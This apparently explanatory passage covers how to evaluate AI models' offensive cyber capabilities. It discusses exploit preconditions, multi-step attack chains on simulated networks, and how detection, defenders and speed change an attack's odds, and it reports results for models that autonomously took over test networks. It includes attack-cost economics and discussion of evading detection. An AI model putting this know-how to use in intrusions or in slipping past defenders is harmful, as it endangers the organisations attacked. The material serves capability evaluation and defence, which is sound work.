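The best way to measure what a piece of information contributes is to run the test with and without it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 15 known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published description and 1 (7%) when it didn't. The experiment was small and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the size of the gap is of historical interest. Astra's browser attack shows that a current model can sometimes succeed without a description.

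Results from ExploitGym also show that a model doesn't always need what the testers supply. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised control on 226 tasks, but on 69 of these it used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw on 90 of its 210. Some of these other flaws may have been already known flaws in old software, and others were close to the supplied flaw, so the models might not have found them without that starting point. ExploitGym lets testers withhold the triggering input, the description and the patch separately, which would help show how much each contributes.

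A dispute over Mythos Preview concerned the same question. Anthropic had highlighted flaws that the model found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who works at a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, AISLE, argued that much cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. Fort showed eight models the faulty FreeBSD function by itself, with some context about where its data came from, and all eight found the flaw. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of eight models fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, from a single prompt.

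*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. Fort accepts that the tests don't show cheap models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish, but argues that well-designed software around a model can do much of the work of narrowing down where to look.

A follow-up by Fort shows why the narrowing down matters. Six models examined the faulty FreeBSD function three times each and found the flaw in all 18 runs. They also reported a flaw that was no longer there in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired function. At that false-alarm rate, a model checking a program with 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, would flag about 666 sound functions along with the faulty one. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the faulty one, but even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms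 for one real flaw.

Tests on more code support both sides to some extent. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that AISLE's scanning software found the FreeBSD flaw with a small OpenAI model for under $100. The author then ran the same software over about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a repeat run found it among many false alarms. Cheap models can clearly recognise some serious flaws when given the right code. Whether they can find those flaws affordably in a large program depends on how well the surrounding software filters out mistakes.

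### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In Anthropic's work on Firefox in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Both exploits depended on another kind of precondition, a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's protections, including its sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that the full browser would have stopped them.

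Anthropic later turned this work into a standard test, on which Mythos Preview did far better. According to the summary *Firefox 147*, the model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found and has to develop an exploit, again without the browser's sandbox. Supplying the crashes saves work that AI can already do, since an older model found them. The missing sandbox matters more, because an attacker can't remove the sandbox from someone else's browser and would need another flaw to get past it.

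In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues reran the tasks the models had succeeded at, this time with standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21.

In June 2026 Anthropic tested what models could do with newly published patches. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the flaw. Attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the fix. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, Mythos Preview developed eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It completed the first exploit within an hour of the patch becoming available, 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser.

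The Windows part of the study used 21 flaws and gave the model less to start with. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the model had only what an attacker would have on the day of the patch. This included the program files before and after the fix but not the source code. Mythos Preview still produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. That is 38% of the Windows flaws, compared with 44% of the Firefox ones. The targets and the definition of success also differed, so the similar rates don't show whether source code matters. But the Windows result is easier to apply to real attackers, because they can get everything the model had.

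### What a precondition costs an attacker

The harder a precondition is for an attacker to meet, the more it matters. In the hospital example, the attacker had a one-in-ten chance of obtaining a login, which cut the chance of success to a tenth. If s is the chance that an attacker can meet a precondition, a reader who ignores it overstates the danger by a factor of 1/s. For a public patch, s is close to 1, so ignoring the precondition makes almost no difference.

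Attackers often start with stolen credentials, so a test that begins with a working login describes a common kind of attack. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, among breaches not caused by errors or insiders, 22% began with the abuse of credentials. The security firm Mandiant put the share at 16% in *M-Trends 2025*, among intrusions it had investigated and could trace to a starting point.

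But both percentages give the share of successful attacks that began with credentials. Neither estimates s, the chance that an attacker can get credentials for a given target. For example, if 100 of 10,000 organisations suffered a breach in a year and 22 of those breaches began with stolen credentials, attackers would have used credentials to breach only 0.22% of the organisations. The value of s would be higher than that, since some attackers obtain a login and then fail, but nobody could calculate it from the 22%.

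Some criminals break into networks and sell the access to others. The security company Rapid7 found in its *2025 Access Brokers Report* that the average starting price was just over $2,700. A ransomware gang that will attack any organisation able to pay can choose from whatever is on sale, so s is close to 1 for the gang. A spy who wants to enter one particular ministry may find no access to it for sale. AISI's range The Last Ones begins with initial network access, so its results apply much more directly to the gang than to the spy.

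When attackers can buy what they need, the price is a better measure than s. Let m be the price of access, a the cost of running the model, and p the chance of success. If every failure uses up the access, the cost per success is:

(m + a) / p

Suppose each attempt requires $2,700 of access and a $100 run, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. Each success then costs about $9,300, compared with about $330 if access were free. That would be worth paying for an attack likely to earn $100,000, but not for one likely to earn $5,000. Making the model ten times cheaper to run would save only $300 per success, because access is almost all of the cost.

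Preconditions make up more of an attack's total cost as models make the other steps cheaper. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of the kind in ExploitBench, including flaws that are already public. Mythos Preview's 123 main runs on the benchmark cost an average of about $204 each, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* similarly reports a cost of under $2,000 per exploit in the June study. Anthropic points out, in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Scarce expertise used to hold back exploit development more than any other step. If that is no longer true, the other steps will increasingly determine how many attacks succeed.

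One objection to judging preconditions by their difficulty is that the attackers who can meet them may need AI least. A group skilled enough to steal an administrator's password can probably carry out the rest of an attack by itself, so a model that starts with the password may add little. This is a good reason to ask which attackers a test represents. But the objection is weaker because access is also sold, so a buyer with few skills can pay someone else for the difficult first step and use a model for the rest.

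An attacker can also meet a precondition with an earlier attack. For example, a browser exploit that runs commands as the logged-in user could give the attacker the ordinary account access that an operating-system attack needs, if both work on the same machine.

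## From single steps to a complete attack

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. On a company network, an intruder might have to map the machines, find a password, use it to reach a second machine and gain greater rights there before getting to any valuable data. A model that is good at each of these steps may still rarely finish the whole sequence, while one with mediocre scores on separate tasks may finish more often than one would expect from those scores, for instance because it can retry after a failure.

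### Multiplying the steps

For an attack with n steps, the chance of completing it is:

P(complete) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

Each term is the chance of passing a step once the model has passed all the earlier ones. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. If every term were the same, the chance of completing 32 steps would be:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
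|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that passes each step 95% of the time would complete the attack only about a quarter as often as one that passes each step 99% of the time. Tests of a single step can easily miss the difference between these rates, because a model with a true rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing 20 trials in a row.

A success rate per step also means little unless the report defines a step. If testers merged the 32 steps into 16 larger ones, a model that passed 95% of the original steps would pass about 90% of the larger ones, and its chance of completing the attack would still be 19%. A reader who mistakenly applied the 95% rate to the 16 larger steps would calculate a 44% chance.

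Retries can make up for a low success rate. A model that passes each step half the time and gets only one try per step would complete a 32-step attack about once in four billion attempts. With five independent tries per step, its chance of passing each step rises to 96.9% (1 − 0.5⁵), and its chance of completing the attack to about 36%.

### When the simple product fails

The formula is correct whenever each term takes the earlier steps into account. It can give a badly wrong result when the terms are success rates from separate tasks, because this treats the steps as independent.

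The steps of an attack often succeed or fail for the same reasons, so multiplying their success rates can give the wrong rate for the whole attack. For a model that passes each of 32 steps on 95% of networks, multiplying gives 19%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if the model fails every step on the same 5% of networks, and it could be as low as 0% if the model fails each step on a different set of networks.

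Shared causes also make retrying a step less useful, just as they do for repeated attempts at a whole task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites evidence for whole tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When agents ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

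An attacker may also have more than one route to the goal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can try every route from those who must choose one. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 51% of the time. A fixed list of steps can therefore understate the danger from a model that finds its own way round an obstacle. AISI built its harder range, Zero Energy, without planting a route, so nobody could list in advance the steps a successful attack would need.

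Some steps allow only one try, perhaps because a failure locks the account the attacker is using. The model with five tries at each of 32 steps has a 36% chance of completing the attack. If one of those steps allowed only one try, with the same 50% chance of success per try, the model's chance of completing the attack would fall to 19%. With two such steps, it would fall to 10%. A model can't complete a chain more often than it passes the hardest step, however good it is at the others.

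Predicting success at a long attack from results on shorter tasks would be easier if the risk of failure followed a known pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this risk stays constant throughout a task, because a task is a series of steps that could each end the attempt. An agent's success rate would then halve with every fixed increase in task length, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

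Zhao shows that curves of success against task length can't settle this, because agents tend to last longest on easier tasks. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 70% chance on the other half. They get through the first hour on 60% of tasks, and on those tasks they get through the second hour 75% of the time. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall from 40% to 25%, although it stays the same on every task.

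Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Using METR's older data and several assumptions that can't be checked against it, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models. With newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. There is therefore no reliable rule for predicting the outcome of a long attack from results on short tasks, so it is better to run the whole attack.

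### Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones

AISI designed The Last Ones for this purpose. It simulates an attack on a small company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps and never completed the attack.

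AISI also tested Mythos Preview on separate capture-the-flag tasks. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks and around 93% of the time on the level below, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. If each of the range's 32 steps had an independent 93% chance of success, the model would complete the range about 10% of the time. At 73% per step, it would complete the range about once in 24,000 attempts.

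The observed rate was 30%. The capture-the-flag tasks aren't the steps of the range, and the model could retry steps within a run, so neither calculation is a fair prediction. But someone with only the capture-the-flag scores could not have predicted whether the model would complete the range often, occasionally or almost never.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. Because the range had no defenders, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

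The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard, raising the completion rate from 30% to 60% would require the success rate on each step to rise by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 in earlier figures. Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons of the two models used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, which helps explain why some people saw little difference between them. A report should therefore identify the version tested, since one model name may cover several.

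### Why 22 of 32 steps is not 69% of an attack

The average of 22 steps includes both complete and incomplete attempts. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18. Ten attempts that all stopped at step 22 would give the same average, as would six complete attempts and four that stopped at step 7. An average of 22 is therefore possible with anywhere from zero to six complete attempts.

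Steps also differ in difficulty. If the steps came in order and were equally hard, a model that completed the whole attack in 30% of attempts would average about 18 steps overall and about 12 in its failed attempts. Mythos Preview got further than that before failing. Perhaps the later steps were harder or some attempts ran out of tokens near the end, but seven failed attempts are too few for a firm conclusion.

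The steps also don't benefit an attacker equally. A criminal who wants to lock every machine and demand a ransom may gain almost nothing from an attack that stops at step 22, while a spy who wants one set of files may have them well before then. AISI's graph of the results marks the significant milestones in the attack, which are more useful to defenders and policymakers than the percentage of steps completed.

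The average number of steps completed is worth reporting alongside the completion rate. Before Mythos Preview, every model had a completion rate of zero on this range, and only the average showed that newer models were getting closer to completing it. However, the average alone doesn't show whether any attempt succeeded.

### Steps that the model never reached

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April tests, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, and The Decoder reports that it never reached the industrial part.

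A step that no attempt reaches has 0 successes in 0 trials. Recording it as 0 out of 10 would treat missing data as evidence of safety. This matters to a factory or power company because an attacker may get past the IT network another way, such as by paying an insider, and use the model only for the industrial steps. The April test gave no information about how well that would work.

In AISI's next round of tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could do the industrial steps at least some of the time. A plant operator reassured by the April result would have had to reconsider a month later.

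The same problem affects steps that only a few attempts reach. If three out of ten attempts reach a step and all three pass it, there are only three trials of that step. Those attempts may also have gone unusually well up to that point, so the model might do worse at the same step after a less successful start.

### GPT-6 Astra on three kinds of test

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra range from isolated skills to attacks on real products. Its Atomic Challenges are well-scoped tasks in three areas. CyScenarioBench asks a model to carry out a multi-stage attack from beginning to end, which includes planning, adapting and recovering from failures along the way. FrontierCyber gives the model a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, without a planted flaw or a set route. Some of its challenges require finding a new flaw, and others require exploiting a known one in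 a realistic configuration. Irregular reports these results for Astra and an earlier OpenAI model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

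Astra had little room to improve on the isolated network attacks, but it more than doubled Sol's success rate on the multi-stage scenarios. Small improvements at each step could compound into a gap like that. In a 20-step chain, increasing the success rate at each step from 93.7% to 97.4% would raise the completion rate from 27% to 59%. The real scenarios may have different numbers of steps, and Astra may also be better at planning. Either way, an evaluator who tested only the isolated network attacks would have missed most of the improvement.

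Evasion barely improved. If an attack required the model to pass one evasion task of average difficulty on a single try, Astra and Sol would each complete the attack at most about half the time. Their other skills would matter much less in such an attack than in one where nobody was watching.

Irregular assigns FrontierCyber's difficulty tiers by predicting how difficult each challenge will be, which may explain why Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones.

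The flaws Astra found in FrontierCyber show that success on a real product may be only one step of an attack. Astra exploited a zero-day in a widely used database to run commands with the database server's privileges, but an attacker would first need network access to the server. Another zero-day, in a browser's JavaScript engine, worked in a configuration without the browser's content sandbox, so a complete attack would also need a way out of the sandbox. A third flaw let a phone app that could read text messages also change or delete them, but an attacker would first have to get such an app onto the phone.

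### Starting the model partway through

Testers can collect evidence about later steps by setting up the environment as if the earlier ones had succeeded and starting the model there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test of this kind that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. The researchers divided a task into four milestones and ran each of two early Gemini models ten times from the start of each milestone. Without help, each model failed all 40 of its runs.

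How reassuring those failures are depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries, each at a single milestone, an agent could make while they remain 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The 40 failures support that claim for at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps all its progress.

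The difference comes from the arithmetic of retries. For k milestones, a small chance p of passing each one, and B tries in total, the chance of completing the task is approximately:

Back to the beginning after each failure: B × pᵏ

All progress kept: (B × p)ᵏ / k!

The second approximation holds only while B × p is small. In a larger case, an agent might have 100 tries in total to pass four milestones, with a 1% chance of passing the current milestone on each try. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, an exact calculation gives about 1.8%. An intruder removed from a network by defenders may have to start again, while someone developing an exploit on their own computer keeps whatever already works. Many attacks fall between these two cases.

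Both calculations rely on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the model succeeds at least as often from a prepared starting point as it does after reaching that point by itself, whatever happened along the way. The tests don't check this. A model that has worked through the earlier steps may have useful notes and a better understanding of the network, which would make it more successful than one that starts fresh. Earlier research cited in the paper shows that milestone tests can understate how often a model completes a whole task. The calculations also exclude alternative routes and skipped milestones.

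Testing steps separately could also overestimate a model's ability to complete the whole attack. A prepared starting point may be tidier than one the model would create, with no broken connections or half-finished work, and a model that has used most of its token budget on earlier steps may have too little left for the rest.

Testers could partly check the assumption by comparing results from prepared starting points with results from complete runs. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison on harmless tasks. It measures a model's skill at subtasks, such as estimating the height of a block, and uses the results to predict how well the model could do at a larger task, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It then compares the prediction with the model's actual performance. If such predictions proved accurate for the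 early steps of an attack, testers would have more reason to trust them for later steps that complete runs rarely reach.

### Risk models built from steps

Some researchers combine evidence about separate steps to estimate the risk from whole attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* by looking at attackers' costs. They studied over 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack and identified the stages that were hardest for attackers. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 separate challenges that required skills for those stages. The model solved 11, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

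Concentrating on the most expensive stages of an attack is sensible, but which stages those are changes as models improve. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 is spent developing an exploit. A model that cuts the cost of that stage by 90% saves $54,000, while the same percentage cut to a $5,000 stage would save only $4,500. After the first cut, exploit development costs $6,000, and the other stages account for $40,000 of the remaining $46,000.

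The weakness of this approach is how it links the challenges to the costs. Solving a challenge shows that a model can do one task of a certain type, but not how much time or money a real attacker would save on that stage, or whether the model could carry its work over to the next one.

In a project led by the research group SaferAI, Murray and colleagues went further and estimated annual losses in dollars. For each of nine attack scenarios, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, using up to 14 categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior. Experts estimated how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks.

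The product is very sensitive to errors in the estimates. With ten steps, estimating 80% for each gives an 11% chance of success, and estimating 85% gives 20%. Few experts could reliably tell 80% from 85% for a step they had never seen an AI model attempt, yet using the higher figure nearly doubles the estimated losses.

The expert evidence was also thin. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and an AI model simulating experts made the estimates for the rest. For the scenario both covered, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of the time reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts giving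 narrower ranges than the original estimates.

The model's structure adds errors in both directions. It treats each step as necessary and as either a complete success or a complete failure. It also includes only one path through each attack, which tends to understate the risk. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't respond with new measures, which tends to overstate the risk.

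Murray and colleagues rightly recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method is still useful because it sets out every estimate separately, so two experts who disagree about the total can find the step that causes the disagreement and look for evidence about it. Results from complete runs on a cyber range could replace some of the guesses, although their relevance would still depend on how closely the range resembled the networks in the scenario.

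### What to report about a chain

A report on a multi-step test should list the steps and say how many attempts reached and passed each one. The table below does this for Heron 2, the invented model that took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts:

| Step | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that passed it | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain an employee's login | – | – | Testers supplied the login |
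| Map the network | 10 | 10 | |
| Gain an administrator's rights | 10 | 9 | One attempt ran out of tokens |
| Reach the central server | 9 | 8 | One attempt repeated the same failed approach |
| Take control of the network | 8 | 8 | |
| Disable the backups | – | – | Not tested |

Multiplying the success rates for the four tested steps gives 10/10 × 9/10 × 8/9 × 8/8 = 8/10. The rates can be multiplied because each one counts only the attempts that reached that step. Of the two attempts that failed, the one that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with a larger budget. More tokens would probably have helped the other less, because it kept repeating a failed approach.

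The report should also record any human help, including when it came and what the person told the model. If a tester gives a hint at the third step, the report should count the unassisted attempt as ending there and record the later steps separately as assisted. The hint then doesn't inflate the completion rate, and the testers still learn about the later steps. In its 2024 work, Google DeepMind also measured expert help in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

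The list should also include steps that the testers supplied or left out, because a reader may care about them most. For example, the hospital's head of IT could see from the first row that stronger login checks might stop the attack before it reaches the part that Heron 2 is good at. The last row would show that the test provides no evidence about whether the hospital could restore its records from backups.

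## How test networks differ from defended networks

An attack that works on a simulated network may fail on a real one that people are monitoring. A real network can also be easier to attack, because it may have weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate. AISI's Zero Energy range is easier to attack than real networks in some ways and harder in others.

### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers used threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might proceed and planning defences to match. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal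 traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious activity.

In earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, AISI planted a route for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy because it wanted to test whether models could find and exploit one by themselves, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each model began on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login. AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

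| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But an attacker can't know in advance which run will be the quickest. Starting 12 runs at once and stopping them all when the first one finished would take about five hours, but it would cost roughly $600 to $700 if every run had a similar hourly cost. The best run's figures also tend to improve simply because testers do more runs. The median is a better guide to a typical attack, and the mean is better for estimating the cost of many attacks, because a few very long runs can push the mean well above the median.

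The Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and gave the models no internet access. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team watched the network or responded to alerts. AISI also switched off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. The systems had security patches only up to a date before September 2026.

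A router configuration error gave the models a further advantage that AISI hadn't intended. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine, though they still had no passwords or other credentials. AISI says they effectively began from assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Even with the extra access, Sol failed every attempt at the range.

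Because of the router error, Zero Energy is mainly evidence about how often a model takes over a network once inside, and much less about how often it gets in. AISI plans to measure the two separately in the next version of the range, which will have one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold. If a model succeeded in 6 of 12 runs from outside and 12 of 12 from the foothold, getting in would seem to be its main difficulty. If it succeeded every time from both, the router error probably made little difference to the original result.

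AISI concludes that both Astra models can compromise a more secure network without human help, and that AI cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. It also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate the models Critical. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. The router error weakens this support a little, because the attacks skipped part of the beginning.

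AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve its performance. If a model solves a range every time, the results also don't show how much harder a network it could handle. But this is a floor on the model's capability, not on the danger to real networks, because adding a security team could bring the success rate well below 100% without any change in the model.

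### The differences one by one

The table shows how each common feature of a test network affects the difficulty of an attack, compared with a real target.

| Feature of the test network | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses | Easier, because a route certainly exists |
| Missing automated security controls | Easier |
| No active defenders | Easier |
| No cost for setting off an alert | Easier |
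| Small size | Either way: fewer openings, but less to search |
| No cloud services | Either way: fewer openings, but fewer security tools |
| No real users | Usually harder, because there is nobody to deceive |
| No internet access for the model | Harder |

On a real network, an attacker might search for weeks without finding a way in. Planting weaknesses in a test network removes that risk, but real networks usually have some that nobody planted, as Zero Energy's router did. Earlier intruders can also leave openings. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress on the same system.

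Planting a route also makes a failure easier to interpret. If a model fails on a network without a planted route, there may have been no route to find. This isn't a concern for Sol's failures on Zero Energy, because the Astra models later showed that a route existed.

Automated controls can make a large difference, as standard software protections did in ExploitGym. Credential Guard, which AISI had to switch off, protects stored login secrets that an intruder could use to move between machines. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) experiments, which used other simulated networks, every successful move between machines relied on credentials. If the Astra models moved around Zero Energy in the same way, Credential Guard might have stopped or slowed some of their runs.

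Endpoint protection is also less effective without staff to monitor it. It blocks some actions automatically but only raises alerts about others. It often reports the steps of an attack as separate alerts, so someone has to notice that they are related.

The effect of network size depends on how common weaknesses are and how long they take to find. Suppose each machine has an independent 1% chance of having a weakness a model could exploit. A network of 20 machines would have an 18% chance of containing at least one weak machine, compared with 99% for a network of 500. But a model might run out of tokens before finding a weak one among 500.

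Zero Energy has no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. Leaving them out removes cloud-based security tools, but also some weaknesses an attacker might exploit. For example, when AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, it found a previously unnoticed error in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

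Test networks lack real users, which mostly makes it harder for a model to get in, because it can't send anyone a deceptive email. The lack of users also makes the job easier for defenders, if there are any, because users' ordinary activity can hide an attack. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested AI defenders with and without simulated users. The defender with the best overall score led largely because of its lower defence costs, and it acted more cautiously than two of the others. A company faces a similar trade-off, since disconnecting a machine may stop an intruder but also stops someone's work.

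Real attackers can use the internet to read documentation and download tools, so keeping the models offline probably made Zero Energy harder for them.

### Time and the cost of an alert

Alerts have no consequences for a model on a test network without defenders, so it has little reason to avoid setting them off. On a defended network, the same behaviour could get the model removed before it finished. A model with information about the defenders might set off fewer alerts, but this could slow it down or lead it to skip useful steps. A test without defenders therefore can't show how often the model would be caught or how it would behave when trying to avoid detection.

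For this reason, AISI draws no conclusion about whether the Astra models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network. The closest evidence on detection comes from Irregular's test of evasion skills, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about half the time.

The speed of an attack matters much more when defenders are present. Let T be the time an attack needs and D the average time defenders take to find and remove an intruder. If they are equally likely to do so in any hour, the chance that the attack finishes first is:

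P(finish before removal) = e^(−T/D)

Using the median times from Zero Energy for T gives these figures:

| Average time to remove an intruder | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 78% | 91% |
| One day | 17% | 53% |
| Eight hours | 0.5% | 15% |

Both models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. But the newer model is faster, so it would succeed about three times as often against defenders who took a day on average to stop an attack. Reports should therefore give the duration of each successful run, even if nobody was defending the network.

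These percentages only illustrate the effect of speed. They could be too low, because a model may do some of its work on its own machine, where the target's defenders can't see it. They could be too high if the model's first actions set off several serious alerts.

Testers without a live security team could record every alert and ask experienced defenders afterwards when they would have intervened. This would cost much less than staffing every run and give a rough estimate of how many successful runs would still have succeeded against defenders, though it wouldn't show how the model would have responded to being blocked.

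### What changed when testers added defenders

Few published studies from 2026 test an AI attacker against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April, provides the clearest comparison, using several simulated networks of up to about 30 machines. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time when nobody responded, and 0% to 55% when AI agents defended the networks.

The two sets of figures are ranges across different scenarios, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the average effect. The ranges overlap between 41% and 55%, so the hardest undefended scenario was no easier for the attacker than the most vulnerable defended one. The attackers and defenders were both AI systems from early 2026. Astra might do better than those attackers, and a human security team might do better or worse than those defenders.

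The choice of defender made a large difference. On one company network, a small model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a frontier model took about two hours. The small model also removed malicious software that the frontier model left in place. If removal immediately followed detection, the formula above would give a one-hour attack a 5% chance of finishing against the faster defender and a 61% chance against the slower one. Monitoring was also critical in the experiments, since defenders can't respond to activity they can't see.

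*AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark from June 2026, gives some evidence about how AI attackers get caught. The attackers set off honeypots, decoy systems that alert defenders when touched, and left other warning signs when under pressure from defences. They also missed some openings, failed at multi-step attacks after getting in, and performed inconsistently across repeated runs. These results predate both Astra models, which might make fewer such mistakes.

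Other tests study AI defenders without an active attacker. *SecRespond* (2026) has AI agents investigate 10 machines after an attack and propose repairs. The cases are based on patterns from 372 real compromised cloud machines. Each agent works from a frozen copy of the machine, so the attacker can't react to its actions. An AI defender that scored well might therefore struggle against an active attacker, much as an AI attacker tested without defenders might struggle on a defended network.

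Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders because current models are too capable for simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A report should therefore describe the defenders as carefully as it describes the model, including whether they were people or AI agents, what they could see, which hours they covered and what they were allowed to do.

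### Two organisations under the same attack

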